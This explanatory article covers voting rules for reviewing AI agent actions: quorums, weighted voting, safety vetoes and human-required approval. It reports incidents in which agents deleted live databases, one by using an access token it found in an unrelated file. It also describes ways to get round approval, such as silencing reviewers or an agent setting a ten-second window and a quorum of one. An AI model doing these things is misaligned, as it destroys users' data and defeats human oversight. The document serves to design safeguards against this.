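# Quorum, weighted voting, safety veto and human-required rules: how AI systems combine approvals and objections

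## What a decision rule does with a set of approvals

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions, such as running commands, changing settings, paying invoices and deleting files. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so an organisation may want them reviewed first by other AI agents, by people, or by a program that checks them against written policies. Each reviewer can approve or object, and they will not always agree, so the organisation needs a decision rule to combine their answers into one. Parliaments and company boards have long used such rules, and game theorists have studied them since the 1940s. Their use with AI agents is recent, and most of the designs discussed here date from 2026.

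Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, describe three cases in which an agent deleted a live company database. In July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted one during a declared freeze on changes. In February 2026 an agent moving infrastructure for DataTalks.Club ran a command that destroyed the database and its automatic snapshots. In April 2026 an agent at the software company PocketOS had a credential problem in a test environment, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held both the live database and its backups. The agents' instructions did not prevent any of these deletions, but each time the data was recovered from a layer the agent could not reach.

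The PocketOS deletion took a single call and, by the founder's account, nine seconds. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) scores the incident as an insurer might and lists what would have improved the company's position. Production credentials, deletion powers and backups would have been out of the agent's technical reach or behind independent approval, and the provider would have kept backups where the same call could not destroy them. Of these measures, only independent approval needs a decision rule.

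As a running example, suppose a database agent has to free disk space and asks to delete the contents of a backup volume. He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, show how an agent could arrive at such a request. The volume is 95% full, and the agent finds a directory on it named "active". It takes the name to mean backups still in progress, but the directory holds the restore points that the live database depends on. An ordinary permission check lets the command through because it is well formed and the agent has permission to run it. Suppose five other agents then review the request, one each for planning, cost, reliability, security and recovery. The planning, cost and reliability agents approve, the security agent rejects, and the recovery agent does not answer.

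### From request to execution

The database agent cannot run the deletion itself, so it starts by writing an action request that precisely describes the operation and its target. In *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, He and Yu (2026) built a full process of this kind for cloud systems. A gateway rewrites the request in a standard form, and a second component adds the information reviewers need to judge it. Every reviewer gets the same file, which includes the current state of the system, the policies that apply, a risk assessment, and the limits of any permission that might be granted.

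Each reviewer then returns a verdict of approve, reject or abstain, and may add an objection or a condition. The decision rule combines the verdicts into one outcome, which is to approve the request, reject it, or escalate it to a higher authority, usually a person. The outcome goes to the enforcement point, the component that carries out or refuses the action. In He and Yu's system, a broker responds to an approval by issuing a temporary credential that permits only the approved action. A credential for shutting down a server, for example, covers only that server, lasts five minutes and requires that the server carry no traffic, which the broker checks again immediately before the call. Every request, even a refused one, gets one record containing the request, the verdicts, the outcome and the result.

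Computer security separated deciding from enforcing long before there were AI agents. ITU (2006), in its recommendation on the access-control language XACML, describes access control as deciding whether to allow a request and enforcing that decision. XACML gives each job its own component. According to TechTarget's *XACML (Extensible Access Control Markup Language)*, a policy enforcement point intercepts the user's request and gets a decision from a policy decision point.

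The drawback of this separation is that a decision is only advice if the enforcement point never checks it. *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026), a draft specification for human approval of agent actions, has the executing component recompute the whole rule from the collected approvals before it acts, so it does not rely on the honesty of whoever collected them. Each approval also carries a fingerprint of the exact action, so an approval for deleting one volume cannot be used to delete another. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for a control layer around agents, evaluates the request again after a person approves a suspended action, and runs the action only if that second evaluation permits it.

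### The rule as a function

Write *n* for the number of reviewers. A decision rule is then a function

$$f : \{\text{reject, abstain, approve}\}^n \to \{\text{reject, escalate, approve}\}$$

With five reviewers there are 3⁵ = 243 possible sets of verdicts, and a complete rule gives an outcome for every one of them, including the combinations that its designer never pictured. He and Yu give a compact example in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*. Their rule returns

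- reject, if a reviewer with veto rights rejects, or if at least *r* reviewers reject;
- approve, if neither of those holds and at least *k* reviewers approve;
- escalate, in every other case.

The numbers *k* and *r* and the list of veto holders vary with the risk of the action. In the prototype, a low-risk change needs three approvals from at least two kinds of reviewer, and a high-risk change needs four from at least three kinds. Certain kinds of reviewer can also veto changes to some protected resources.

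The recovery agent has not answered, and the function has no input for silence. Somebody has to decide in advance which verdict a missing answer counts as, or what happens when time runs out. The approval message in sw4rm, a protocol for coordinating agents, has a field for this that can be set to approve, deny or escalate. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a request for human approval that times out either ends or stays on hold, depending on the organisation's configuration. In Schrock, by contrast, missing evidence always yields "not satisfied".

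Some rules implicitly ignore missing votes. *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (2026) describes a rule that counts only the votes that arrive. If all of them are approvals, the action passes; if any is a veto, it fails; any other mix, or no votes at all, goes to a person. An action can therefore pass when a vote is missing, even though the rule seems strict because a single veto stops the action. In the running example, if the security agent had crashed before voting, only the three approvals would have arrived and the deletion would have passed.

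### Winning coalitions and monotonicity

When reviewers only approve or fail to approve, game theory offers a shorter description of a rule than a list of all 243 cases. *The topology of simple games* (Valentiner and Volić, 2025) gives the standard definitions. A simple game sorts every possible group of players into winning and losing coalitions. A coalition is winning if its approval is enough to pass the proposal, whatever the others do. A winning coalition is minimal if removing any member makes it lose. Under a rule that needs four approvals out of five, the winning coalitions are the five groups of four, which are minimal, and the full group of five. The planning, cost and reliability agents form a losing coalition under that rule, so the deletion does not pass.

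Simple games satisfy one condition, monotonicity, which means that if a group wins, any larger group that contains it also wins. An extra approval therefore never turns a pass into a failure. Monotonicity also means that the minimal winning coalitions completely describe the rule, because every other winning coalition is one of them with members added.

Abstentions and escalations need a version with more levels. In *Axiomatizations for the Shapley-Shubik power index for games*, Kurz, Moyouwou and Touyem (2020) define games in which each voter chooses among several ordered levels of approval and the group's decision has its own ordered levels. If verdicts are ordered reject, abstain, approve and outcomes are ordered reject, escalate, approve, a decision rule for agents is a game of this kind with three levels on each side, provided it meets three conditions. The outcome must be reject if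 everyone rejects, it must be approve if everyone approves, and raising any verdict must never lower it. The rule in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* meets all three conditions as long as both of its thresholds lie between one and the number of reviewers.

A rule that looks sensible can break the last condition. Suppose that a decision counts only if all five reviewers answer, and that a majority of the answers then settles it. Three reviewers approve the deletion, but it fails while the recovery agent is silent because only four have answered. If the recovery agent then rejects the deletion, all five have answered, and it passes with three approvals. A reviewer who opposed the deletion would have done better to stay silent, because an objection counts toward the participation quorum, the minimum number of answers required.

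### Four kinds of rule

A quorum rule, in the sense of an approval threshold, passes an action when at least *k* of *n* reviewers approve. Its practical advantage, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is that up to *n* − *k* reviewers can fail or disagree without blocking the decision.

Weighted voting gives each reviewer a weight and passes an action when the approvers' weights add up to at least a fixed quota. A simple threshold is the special case where every weight is one.

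A safety veto is the right of a named reviewer to block an action whatever the others answer.

A human-required rule holds an action until a person has decided, and no number of machine approvals can stand in for that decision.

Vetoes and human-required rules differ in kind from quorum and weighted voting, under which enough support can outweigh an objection. *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) criticizes any scheme that reduces assessments to one number on these grounds, since an objection that was supposed to be absolute becomes one more quantity to offset. *One Gate Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the contrast as one between preference aggregation and constraint satisfaction. Weights are a reasonable way to choose among several acceptable plans, but they are a poor substitute for a control meant to stop an action on its own, unless the designer sets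 the weights and quota so that the action cannot pass without the objector's approval.

The levels that Kurz and colleagues use also show how vetoes differ from human-required rules. A safety veto requires at least an abstention from its holder, while a human-required rule requires full approval from a person. If the veto holder stays silent and silence counts as abstention, the action can go ahead, but it cannot if the required person stays silent.

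### The running example under each rule

The table applies each rule to the same verdicts. Its last column shows what happens if the recovery agent wakes up and approves.

| Rule | Calculation | Outcome | If the recovery agent then approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of votes cast | 3 of 4 votes approve | Approved | Approved |
| Threshold of four approvals | 3 approvals, 4 needed | Not approved | Approved |
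| Weight 3 for security, 1 for each other; quota 4 | Approving weight 3, 4 needed | Not approved | Approved |
| Security veto | Security rejects | Rejected | Rejected |
| Human-required | No person has decided | Waiting | Waiting |

The threshold and the weights stop the deletion only while the recovery agent stays silent. The weighted rule is easier to misread, because security cannot block a proposal alone even though it holds three of the seven votes. The other four agents together hold four votes, which meets the quota. If the quota were five, they would need security's approval to pass the deletion.

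"Not approved" is also ambiguous, because the request could end there or go to a person. The formula from *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* specifies which. This example uses a rejection threshold of two, counts the recovery agent as abstaining, and ignores the formula's requirement for different kinds of reviewer. The same verdicts can then produce any of the three possible outcomes, depending on the other settings. With an approval threshold of three and no vetoes, the deletion passes. With an approval threshold of four and no vetoes, the request escalates. If the security agent has a veto, the request is rejected.

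Whoever chooses the settings therefore decides much about the deletion before any reviewer looks at it. The choice is a governance decision for the people who answer for the data, even if it is made in a configuration file. It must also be made before the verdicts, because anyone who could pick between a majority rule and a security veto after seeing how the five agents voted could choose the result. Schrock guards against this by tying every approval to a fingerprint of the policy in force, so that an approval given under one version cannot count under another. The party relying on the approvals must also get the policy from its own authenticated source, separate from the bundle of approvals.

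### Agreement and safety

A decision rule computes whether the reviewers agree, which does not establish that the action is safe. In the running example, the three agents that approved could all be right that the deletion frees space as planned, saves money, and does not slow the service. The company might still be unable to restore its database next week, and the agent best placed to know did not answer.

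The word "consensus" can be misleading here because consensus protocols in distributed computing, such as Paxos and Raft, only make several copies of a system apply the same changes in the same order. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu point out that such a protocol, if given the command to delete the restore points, would delete them on every copy. Unlike these protocols, panels of reviewers examine the content of a request, but their approval still has a limited meaning. In *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, He and Yu take it to mean that a request is ready for authorisation on the recorded inputs, and they add that this "does not mean the action is globally optimal". Schrock calls a satisfied quorum "approval evidence, not a complete authorization decision".

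Disagreement does not show that an action is dangerous. If the directory held stale files, the security agent's objection would be a false rejection, and a veto would leave the company's disk about to fill up.

Agreement can still be good evidence of safety, depending on how often each reviewer is right and whether reviewers make mistakes on the same cases. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that agents sharing a base model are prone to making mistakes on the same cases. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu tested a mixed panel, with different models and roles and a rule that combines weights with vetoes, on 500 scenarios modelled on cloud operations. The rate of unsafe approvals fell from 18.5% with a single AI reviewer to 0.3% with the panel. Those two figures alone do not show how much of this large reduction came from the rule and how much from the panel's variety. The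 mixed panel also approved fewer unsafe actions than panels of similar reviewers. The figures exclude ambiguous scenarios, and a request that splits its reviewers three to one may well be ambiguous.

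## Quorums and approval thresholds

The request to delete the backup directory has three approvals, one rejection and one missing answer. Whether that is a quorum depends on which of three meanings the word has.

*Referendums in Europe*, an analysis of the legal rules in European states, distinguishes two kinds of quorum. A quorum of participation makes a vote valid only if enough registered voters take part, while a quorum of approval requires enough of the electorate to vote in favour. For a panel of reviewers, the first corresponds to a participation quorum and the second to an approval threshold. The word has a different meaning in distributed computing. *Byzantine quorum systems* (Malkhi and Reiter, 1998) defines a quorum system as a collection of sets of servers in which any two sets overlap, and calls each set a quorum.

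The deletion meets a participation quorum of four but not an approval threshold of four. The meaning of "quorum" used for servers does not apply here, because it concerns the overlap between two groups and only one group has voted.

### When an objection helps a proposal pass

In the earlier example, every reviewer had to answer to meet the participation quorum of five, and an objection completed the quorum and let the deletion pass. The same thing can happen with a smaller quorum. With a quorum of three and majority rule, approvals from the planning and cost agents alone are not enough to pass the deletion. If the security agent then votes to reject it, that vote completes the quorum and the deletion passes by two votes to one.

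This quorum paradox is a case of what voting theorists call the no-show paradox, in which a voter does better by not voting. *The voter who wasn't there* finds it in simple yes-or-no votes and traces it there to turnout and quorum conditions. (Another paper, *Turnout and quorum in referenda*, uses "quorum paradox" for a different effect, in which a quorum lowers turnout so much that turnout would have exceeded it only if it had not existed.)

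Political campaigners exploit the paradox. *Referendums in Europe* reports that even small minorities opposed to a proposal urge people to abstain, and it therefore calls an approval quorum "considerably preferable". Maniquet and Morelli (2010), in *Approval Quorums Dominate Participation Quorums*, find the same incentive in a formal model. Supporters of the status quo have a reason to stay at home, which can preserve it even when the designer of the vote would have wanted the reform.

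An approval threshold removes the paradox because it counts only approvals, and that count stays the same when an agent rejects instead of staying silent. With a threshold of three, the two approvals are not enough whether the security agent rejects or doesn't vote.

The drawback is that rejections have no weight of their own, so three approvals and two rejections give the same result as three approvals and two missing votes. A designer who wants objections to matter can add a rejection threshold, as He and Yu do in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*. This does not bring back the paradox, because an extra rejection can only move the outcome toward rejection.

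Economists disagree about whether approval quorums work better in real referendums. *Turnout and quorum in referenda* finds the two kinds of quorum essentially equivalent, and *Experimental evidence that quorum rules discourage turnout and promote election boycotts* cites a model in which approval quorums also encourage strategic abstention. Those results depend on voters choosing whether to turn out. Reviewers on a panel answer because the system calls on them, so how the rule counts their answers probably matters more than how it affects turnout.

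### How high to set the threshold

A higher threshold stops more unsafe actions and also more safe ones. To see how much, suppose that each of five reviewers wrongly approves an unsafe action 20% of the time and wrongly rejects a safe one 10% of the time. Suppose also that all five always answer and that their mistakes are independent. If the rule needs *k* approvals, an unsafe action passes when at least *k* reviewers make the mistake of approving it:

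$$P(\text{false approval}) = \sum_{i=k}^{5} \binom{5}{i}\, 0.2^{\,i}\; 0.8^{\,5-i}$$

A safe action fails when fewer than *k* reviewers approve it:

$$P(\text{false rejection}) = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \binom{5}{i}\, 0.9^{\,i}\; 0.1^{\,5-i}$$

For *k* = 4, there are five ways for exactly four reviewers to be wrong about an unsafe action, each with probability 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.00128, for a total of 0.0064. The chance that all five are wrong is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032. The chance that at least four are wrong is therefore 0.00672, or 0.67%. The last two columns of the table apply the rates to 10,000 requests, of which 100 are unsafe.

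| Approvals needed | False approvals | False rejections | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 0.9% | 5.8 | 85 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.67% | 8.1% | 0.67 | 806 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 41% | 0.03 | 4,054 |

A single reviewer would approve 20 of the unsafe requests and reject 990 of the safe ones, so thresholds of three and four produce fewer errors of both kinds. Requiring unanimity nearly eliminates false approvals but rejects four in ten safe requests.

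The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Going from three approvals to four prevents about 5 unsafe approvals and adds about 720 false rejections. That is worthwhile if one unsafe approval does more harm than about 140 false rejections, which is easy to believe when the action could destroy a company's only restore points. Going from four to five is worthwhile only if one unsafe approval does more harm than about 5,000 false rejections. The calculation also changes if requests that fall short go to a person, because a false rejection then takes some of that person's time and the safe action may still go ahead.

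The assumed error rates may be too low. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) measured an AI verifier that checked the results of finished retail tasks. It missed 54 of 137 invalid results (39%) and wrongly rejected 16 of 92 correct ones (17%). Five independent reviewers with those rates would approve 31% of unsafe actions at a threshold of three and 8% at four. They would also reject 21% of safe actions at four and 62% at five. Checking finished work differs from reviewing a proposed action, so the rates may not carry over, but they show that no threshold can make up for weak reviewers without blocking a lot of safe work.

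A strict approval threshold is more practical when people can decide the cases that don't meet it. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) describes a test in which three AI models judged the outcomes of 1,189 yes-or-no questions from a betting market. The best voting method was right on 83.43% of all the questions. When Kota accepted only unanimous answers given with high confidence, 97.87% of the accepted answers were right, but they covered just 47% of the questions and left the rest for people. Much of the gain presumably comes from leaving out the hard questions. All three models were confidently wrong on about 12 of the roughly 560 accepted answers.

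### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for asking several reviewers goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an encyclopedia entry, gives the modern statement. A group decides between two options by majority, and one option is correct. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- every voter has the same probability of being right, and it is greater than one half;
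- whether one voter is right is statistically independent of whether the others are.

The probability that the majority is right then increases toward 1 as the group grows, counting only odd sizes to avoid ties. Each vote is like a toss of a coin weighted toward the correct answer, and with more tosses, most are more likely to land on the correct side. If each reviewer wrongly approves 20% of unsafe actions, a majority vote wrongly approves 10.4% of them with three reviewers, 5.8% with five and 1.2% with eleven.

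Majority voting reduces accuracy when each reviewer is right less than half the time. If each reviewer is right 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time.

A reviewer can have high overall accuracy and still be wrong about most unsafe requests. Suppose 1% of requests are unsafe, and each reviewer approves every safe request but also approves 60% of the unsafe ones. Each reviewer is right 99.4% of the time, yet a majority vote of five reviewers approves 68% of the unsafe requests, and a majority vote of eleven approves 75%. The version of the theorem that suits safety review therefore requires reviewers to be right more often than wrong on safe requests and on unsafe requests separately.

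Independence is harder to secure, because reviewers who never communicate can still make the same mistakes if they work from the same evidence. He and Yu deliberately give every reviewer in their system the same file. If that file wrongly describes the directory as backups in progress, it misleads all five reviewers.

Among cases with the same misleading file, the reviewers' remaining errors may be independent, but most reviewers are probably wrong, so the competence assumption fails. *Jury Theorems* calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence. It rejects the conclusion that very large groups are practically infallible, but argues that the claim that larger groups are more reliable can be defended under weaker assumptions.

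The table above therefore shows what a panel could achieve under favourable conditions. At the other extreme, five reviewers who always give identical answers have a false approval rate of 20% and a false rejection rate of 10% at every threshold. In Kota's experiment, where the models' errors had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69, the best vote beat the best single model by only one percentage point.

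### Overlapping quorums of servers

Distributed computing uses quorums to keep copies of data consistent. Gifford (1979), in *Weighted Voting for Replicated Data*, assigns a number of votes to each copy of a file. To read the file, a program must reach copies that hold at least *r* votes between them, and to write it, copies that hold at least *w* votes. If *V* is the total number of votes, Gifford requires

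$$r + w > V$$

If the votes required for a read and the votes required for a write add up to more than *V*, the total number of votes, any group of copies used for reading must share at least one copy with any group used for writing, because two separate groups could not hold more than *V* votes between them. Every read therefore reaches at least one copy that has the latest write, and version numbers show which copies are up to date.

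The choice of *r* and *w* trades read availability against write availability. In one of Gifford's examples, three copies have one vote each, and each is unavailable 1% of the time. With *r* = 1 and *w* = 3, reading fails only when all three copies are down, about one time in a million, but writing fails when any one of them is down, about 3% of the time. With *r* = *w* = 2, reading and writing would each fail about 0.03% of the time.

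Gifford's copies can be unreachable or out of date, but the scheme assumes that they do not return false data. Malkhi and Reiter drop that assumption and allow up to *f* servers to behave arbitrarily, even maliciously. Computer scientists call such faults Byzantine. With 3*f* + 1 servers and quorums of 2*f* + 1, any two quorums share at least

$$2(2f+1) - (3f+1) = f+1$$

servers, so at least one of the shared servers is correct. For *f* = 1, that means four servers, quorums of three, and an overlap of at least two. The system can also keep working if the faulty servers refuse to answer, because 2*f* + 1 correct ones remain.

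These numbers apply to signed data, which a faulty server can withhold but cannot alter without detection. For unsigned data, Malkhi and Reiter require more than 4*f* servers, and any two quorums must share at least 2*f* + 1 of them, so that the correct servers in the overlap outnumber the faulty ones. With *f* = 1, this takes five servers and quorums of four.

### Agreement on a command is not evidence of its safety

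Suppose two commands compete for the same place in a database's log, one to delete a directory and one to keep it. A correct server signs only one command for each place in the log. Since any two quorums share a correct server, the two commands cannot both obtain a quorum, and copies of the database cannot execute different ones. The same reasoning applies whatever the commands do, so obtaining a quorum does not establish that a command is safe.

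He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, turn this observation into a theorem. They construct a case in which no reviewer is malicious, every signature is genuine and nobody votes twice, yet enough reviewers wrongly approve the same unsafe action that the approval passes every check in the protocol. In their example, several reviewers agree to give a service account write access to a production system without noticing that this breaches the isolation between systems.

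They also prove that no rule can prevent such failures using only the votes and the voters' identities. The same three approvals could arrive whether the directory holds stale files or restore points, and such a rule would give the same outcome in both cases. A guarantee needs something more, such as a deterministic check, a trusted verifier, independent evidence about the action, or a reliable bound on how many reviewers will wrongly approve at once.

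For the last option, He and Yu derive three conditions on the approval threshold *q* in a panel of *N* reviewers with up to *f* malicious members:

- *q* > *f* + *e* stops unsafe actions from passing, where *e* is the largest number of honest reviewers who wrongly approve the same action;
- 2*q* − *N* > *f* prevents two conflicting approvals;
- *q* ≤ *N* − *f* − *u* lets safe actions pass, where *u* is the largest number of honest reviewers who fail to approve one, through error, abstention or silence.

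If honest reviewers make no errors and *N* = 3*f* + 1, only the classical threshold of 2*f* + 1 satisfies all three conditions. Allowing for even one honest error can leave no workable threshold. Suppose one of five reviewers may be malicious and one honest reviewer may fail to approve a safe action. The threshold must be at least four to prevent conflicting approvals, but at most three to ensure that safe actions can pass. With six reviewers, a threshold of four works, provided that no more than two honest reviewers wrongly approve the same unsafe action.

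The condition on conflicting approvals matters only if separate parties could each collect a set of approvals. In the running example, one component collects all the votes and issues one decision, so the condition is unnecessary and three approvals out of five are enough, provided that at most one honest reviewer is wrong about an unsafe action. An organisation that copies the 2*f* + 1 rule from a database protocol may therefore be guarding against conflicts that cannot occur in its system. The classical formula also omits *e*, the number the organisation most needs.

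He and Yu propose estimating *e* and *u* on test cases with known answers. They treat the estimates as bounds that hold with a stated probability, and suggest renewing them whenever a reviewer's model changes and at regular intervals, typically every 30 days.

Quorum sizes designed for servers can mislead when applied to AI reviewers. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) treats a model's errors as crash faults, in which a server stops, and concludes that 2*f* + 1 agents are enough to tolerate *f* errors by majority vote. If at most *f* answers are wrong, the correct ones do form a majority. But a mistaken reviewer's approval still counts, whereas a crashed server sends no answer, and the theory of crash faults gives no reason to expect that at most *f* reviewers will be mistaken.

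The guarantees also depend on servers running a particular algorithm, and asking agents to agree does not make them run it. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents try to agree on one of their starting numbers. The agents had up to 50 rounds of discussion and no stake in which number was chosen. Of 600 runs without a malicious agent, only 41.6% ended in valid agreement, and most of the failures were timeouts or stalled discussions rather than agreement on a wrong value. The agents used small models. The one with 14 billion parameters reached valid agreement in 67.4% of runs and the one with 8 billion in 15.8%, so stronger models may well have less trouble.

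*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) found that agents could fail to agree even when a classical algorithm would have tolerated the number of faulty agents. Adding classical filters around the agents restored agreement on networks where every agent could reach every other. A panel that only approves or rejects can avoid most of this problem by having reviewers answer separately and counting their verdicts with ordinary code.

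### When reviewers do not answer

A missing vote often has a technical cause. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) reports a voting experiment with eight AI models in which 18 of 2,400 ballots were missing because requests failed or the software could not parse the reply. All 18 came from two models, one of which missed 4% of its ballots.

Even occasional silence from reviewers can nearly double false rejections under a strict threshold. If each of the five reviewers in the earlier calculation also fails to answer 5% of the time, then with a threshold of four, false rejections rise from 8.1% to 15.6% and false approvals fall from 0.67% to 0.55%.

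SW4RM's *SW4-001* (2026), a draft extension to its protocol, sets rules for missing answers, which the core protocol leaves undefined. A coordinator sends a proposal to a group of reviewers and collects votes for a limited time, five minutes by default. The quorum can be a fixed number of votes, a fraction of the reviewers asked, or all of them. It is a participation quorum, so votes for and against both count toward it. The default is half of the reviewers asked, which SW4RM calls a majority, although two votes out of four would satisfy it.

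If too few votes arrive, the coordinator "fails closed" by default, escalating the proposal to a person. It can instead be configured to record each missing vote as an abstention with a score and a confidence of zero, or to decide with the votes it has, though SW4RM advises against this last option.

The default may not protect the backup directory. Four of the five reviewers have answered, which meets the quorum, so the coordinator can decide without the recovery agent. However, the draft is ambiguous, because another clause requires the coordinator to apply the failure action for each unavailable reviewer, which would send the deletion to a person.

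The quorum paradox can also recur here. If only the planning and cost agents answer, both with approvals, the request goes to a person. If the security agent also votes within the time limit, even against the deletion, the vote meets the quorum and the deletion passes by majority rule without a person seeing it.

Recording missing votes as zeros has a different problem. If the coordinator weights scores by confidence, votes with zero confidence drop out, and only the available votes decide the result. If it takes a plain average, each missing vote counts as a score of zero, which may mean strong opposition. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a system of five detectors for AI-generated images that never records a failure as zero, because zero would mean complete confidence that an image is real. Because of an earlier fault, the system had presented the verdict of two detectors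 as a consensus of five. Although it is named for a quorum, the system still has no minimum number of working detectors, and it can give a confident answer that is the opposite of the correct one.

However a rule counts a reviewer's silence, it gives someone a reason to delay or disable reviewers. The table shows who gains from doing so under four rules for a panel of five.

| Rule | Who gains from silence | How |
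|---|---|---|
| Four approvals needed, silence is not approval | Someone who wants to block the action | Silencing two reviewers is enough |
| Quorum of three, otherwise escalate | Someone who wants delay, or expects the person to be lenient | Silencing three reviewers forces escalation |
| Quorum of three, otherwise reject; majority of votes cast | A supporter who can silence objectors, or an opponent who stays away | Silencing two of three objectors turns a 2–3 defeat into a 2–1 win |
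| Majority of available votes, no quorum | A supporter who can silence objectors | One approval passes if the other four reviewers are silent |

When an action is hard to undo, blocking it is usually less harmful than wrongly allowing it, which favours approval thresholds and failing closed. SW4RM makes a similar argument about attackers who overload reviewers to prevent a quorum, and advises operators to watch for suspicious patterns of unavailability.

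The draft also recommends that implementations support adjusting the quorum to the number of reviewers available, which could help an attacker who wants an approval. If the quorum is half of the available reviewers, disabling three out of five lowers it from three votes to one. The default avoids this by keeping the quorum at half of the reviewers originally asked.

The draft also allows the coordinator to decide as soon as it has a quorum. Under majority rule, two quick approvals and one rejection could pass the deletion while two more objections have yet to arrive. Deciding early is safe only once the outstanding votes can no longer change the result. With a plain approval threshold, the result is settled as soon as enough approvals arrive.

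The time limit and the quorum settings are fields in the proposal message. If the requesting agent fills in that message and the coordinator accepts the values unchecked, the agent could set a ten-second time limit and a quorum of one. The organisation should set these values itself, or at least set minimums that a proposal cannot lower.

Votes that arrive after the window closes are logged but cannot change the decision. SW4RM recommends a three-minute window for deployments because their validation is often automated. If the recovery agent needed four minutes to test whether the database could still be restored without the directory, its objection would arrive too late to count.

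## Weighted voting

An approval threshold gives every reviewer the same say, even if one of them is far better than the rest at spotting a dangerous deletion. Weighted voting allows for such differences. If *wᵢ* is the weight of reviewer *i* and *q* is the quota, an action passes when

$$\sum_{i\ \text{approves}} w_i \ge q$$

In the running example, the security agent has a weight of 3, the other four agents have a weight of 1 each, and the quota is 4. By the usual measures, the security agent has at least 60% of the influence, more than the three-sevenths (43%) that someone choosing these numbers might expect.

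### Weight is not power

A reviewer's vote matters only when it changes the outcome. If anything short of approval counts as a no, the four smaller agents can vote in 16 ways. If none of them approves, security's three votes fall short of the quota, and if all four approve, the deletion passes whether or not security approves. Security's vote decides the other 14 cases. The planning agent's vote decides only 2 of the 16 ways the other agents can vote, when security alone has approved and when the other three small agents have approved but security has not.

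Game theorists call each such case a swing. The Banzhaf index, which Lionel Penrose invented in 1946 and John Banzhaf later rediscovered, is a reviewer's share of all the swings. Security has 14 swings and the other four agents have 2 each, so its index is 14/22, or 64%. The index that Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed in 1954 is the probability that a reviewer brings the total to the quota when the weights are added one at a time in random order. Security does this when it comes second, third or fourth of the five, so its Shapley–Shubik index is 3/5, or 60%.

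Raising the quota to 5, as in the earlier example, gives security a veto. *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices to Inform the Choice of Voting* (Leech, 2002) gives the general condition that a reviewer can block every action when its weight is greater than the total weight minus the quota. Security's weight is 3, so it has no veto when the quota is 4 and the difference is 3, but it has one when the quota is 5 and the difference is 2.

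Neither index shows that security gains a veto when the quota rises from 4 to 5. Security's Banzhaf index falls to 48%, and its Shapley–Shubik index stays at 60%. Each index combines the power to prevent action with the power to initiate it. *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (Coleman, 1968) measures the two separately. A reviewer's power to prevent action is the fraction of winning groups that would lose without it, and its power to initiate action is the fraction of losing groups that would win if it joined. With a quota of 4, 16 of the 32 possible groups of approvers win, and both of security's fractions are 14/16. With a quota of 5, 11 groups win and all of them include security, so its power to prevent action is 11/11, while its power to initiate action is 11/21.

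| Quota | Winning groups (of 32) | Banzhaf index | Shapley–Shubik index | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 5 | 11 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.03 |

The last four columns are for the security agent. At a quota of 7, every agent has a veto, so the weights no longer matter.

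Coleman's measures suit a review panel better than the Shapley–Shubik index, because a panel reviewing a deletion decides whether to allow an action and has no prize to divide. According to Leech, Coleman objected that the index comes from games in which the winners divide a prize, whereas most collective decisions are about an action whose consequences nobody can bargain over.

All these measures ignore how reviewers vote in practice, and Coleman's treat approval and rejection as equally likely. Suppose instead that each of the four smaller agents independently approves 90% of requests. With a quota of 4, security's vote decides only 34% of the time, because the other four usually all approve. With a quota of 5, it decides 99.6% of the time. When a panel approves most requests, raising the quota by one vote therefore matters more than the indices suggest.

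A veto that depends on vote weights can also disappear by accident. If the organisation adds a sixth reviewer with a weight of 1 and leaves the quota at 5, the other reviewers have five votes, enough to meet the quota without security. Setting the quota as a percentage of the total weight makes it easier to check who has a veto. *Consensus Protocols Architecture*, the documentation for a toolkit called nexus-agents, describes a weighted threshold of 67%. If the toolkit measures that against the total weight, any reviewer with more than 33% of the weight has a veto. But the toolkit also adjusts weights based on performance, so a reviewer could gain or lose a veto without anyone deciding this.

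### The best weights for independent reviewers

If the aim is to be right as often as possible, there is a formula for the weights. Suppose that safe and unsafe requests are equally common, that reviewer *i* is right with probability *pᵢ* about either kind, and that the reviewers' errors are independent. An approval from reviewer *i* is then *pᵢ*/(1 − *pᵢ*) times as likely if the action is safe as if it is unsafe. For a rejection, the ratio is the other way up. Because the errors are independent, the ratios multiply:

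$$\frac{P(\text{votes} \mid \text{safe})}{P(\text{votes} \mid \text{unsafe})} = \prod_{i\ \text{approves}} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \prod_{i\ \text{rejects}} \frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

The action is more likely to be safe than unsafe when this number is greater than 1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the best rule approves when the approvers' total weight exceeds the rejecters', with weights

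$$w_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

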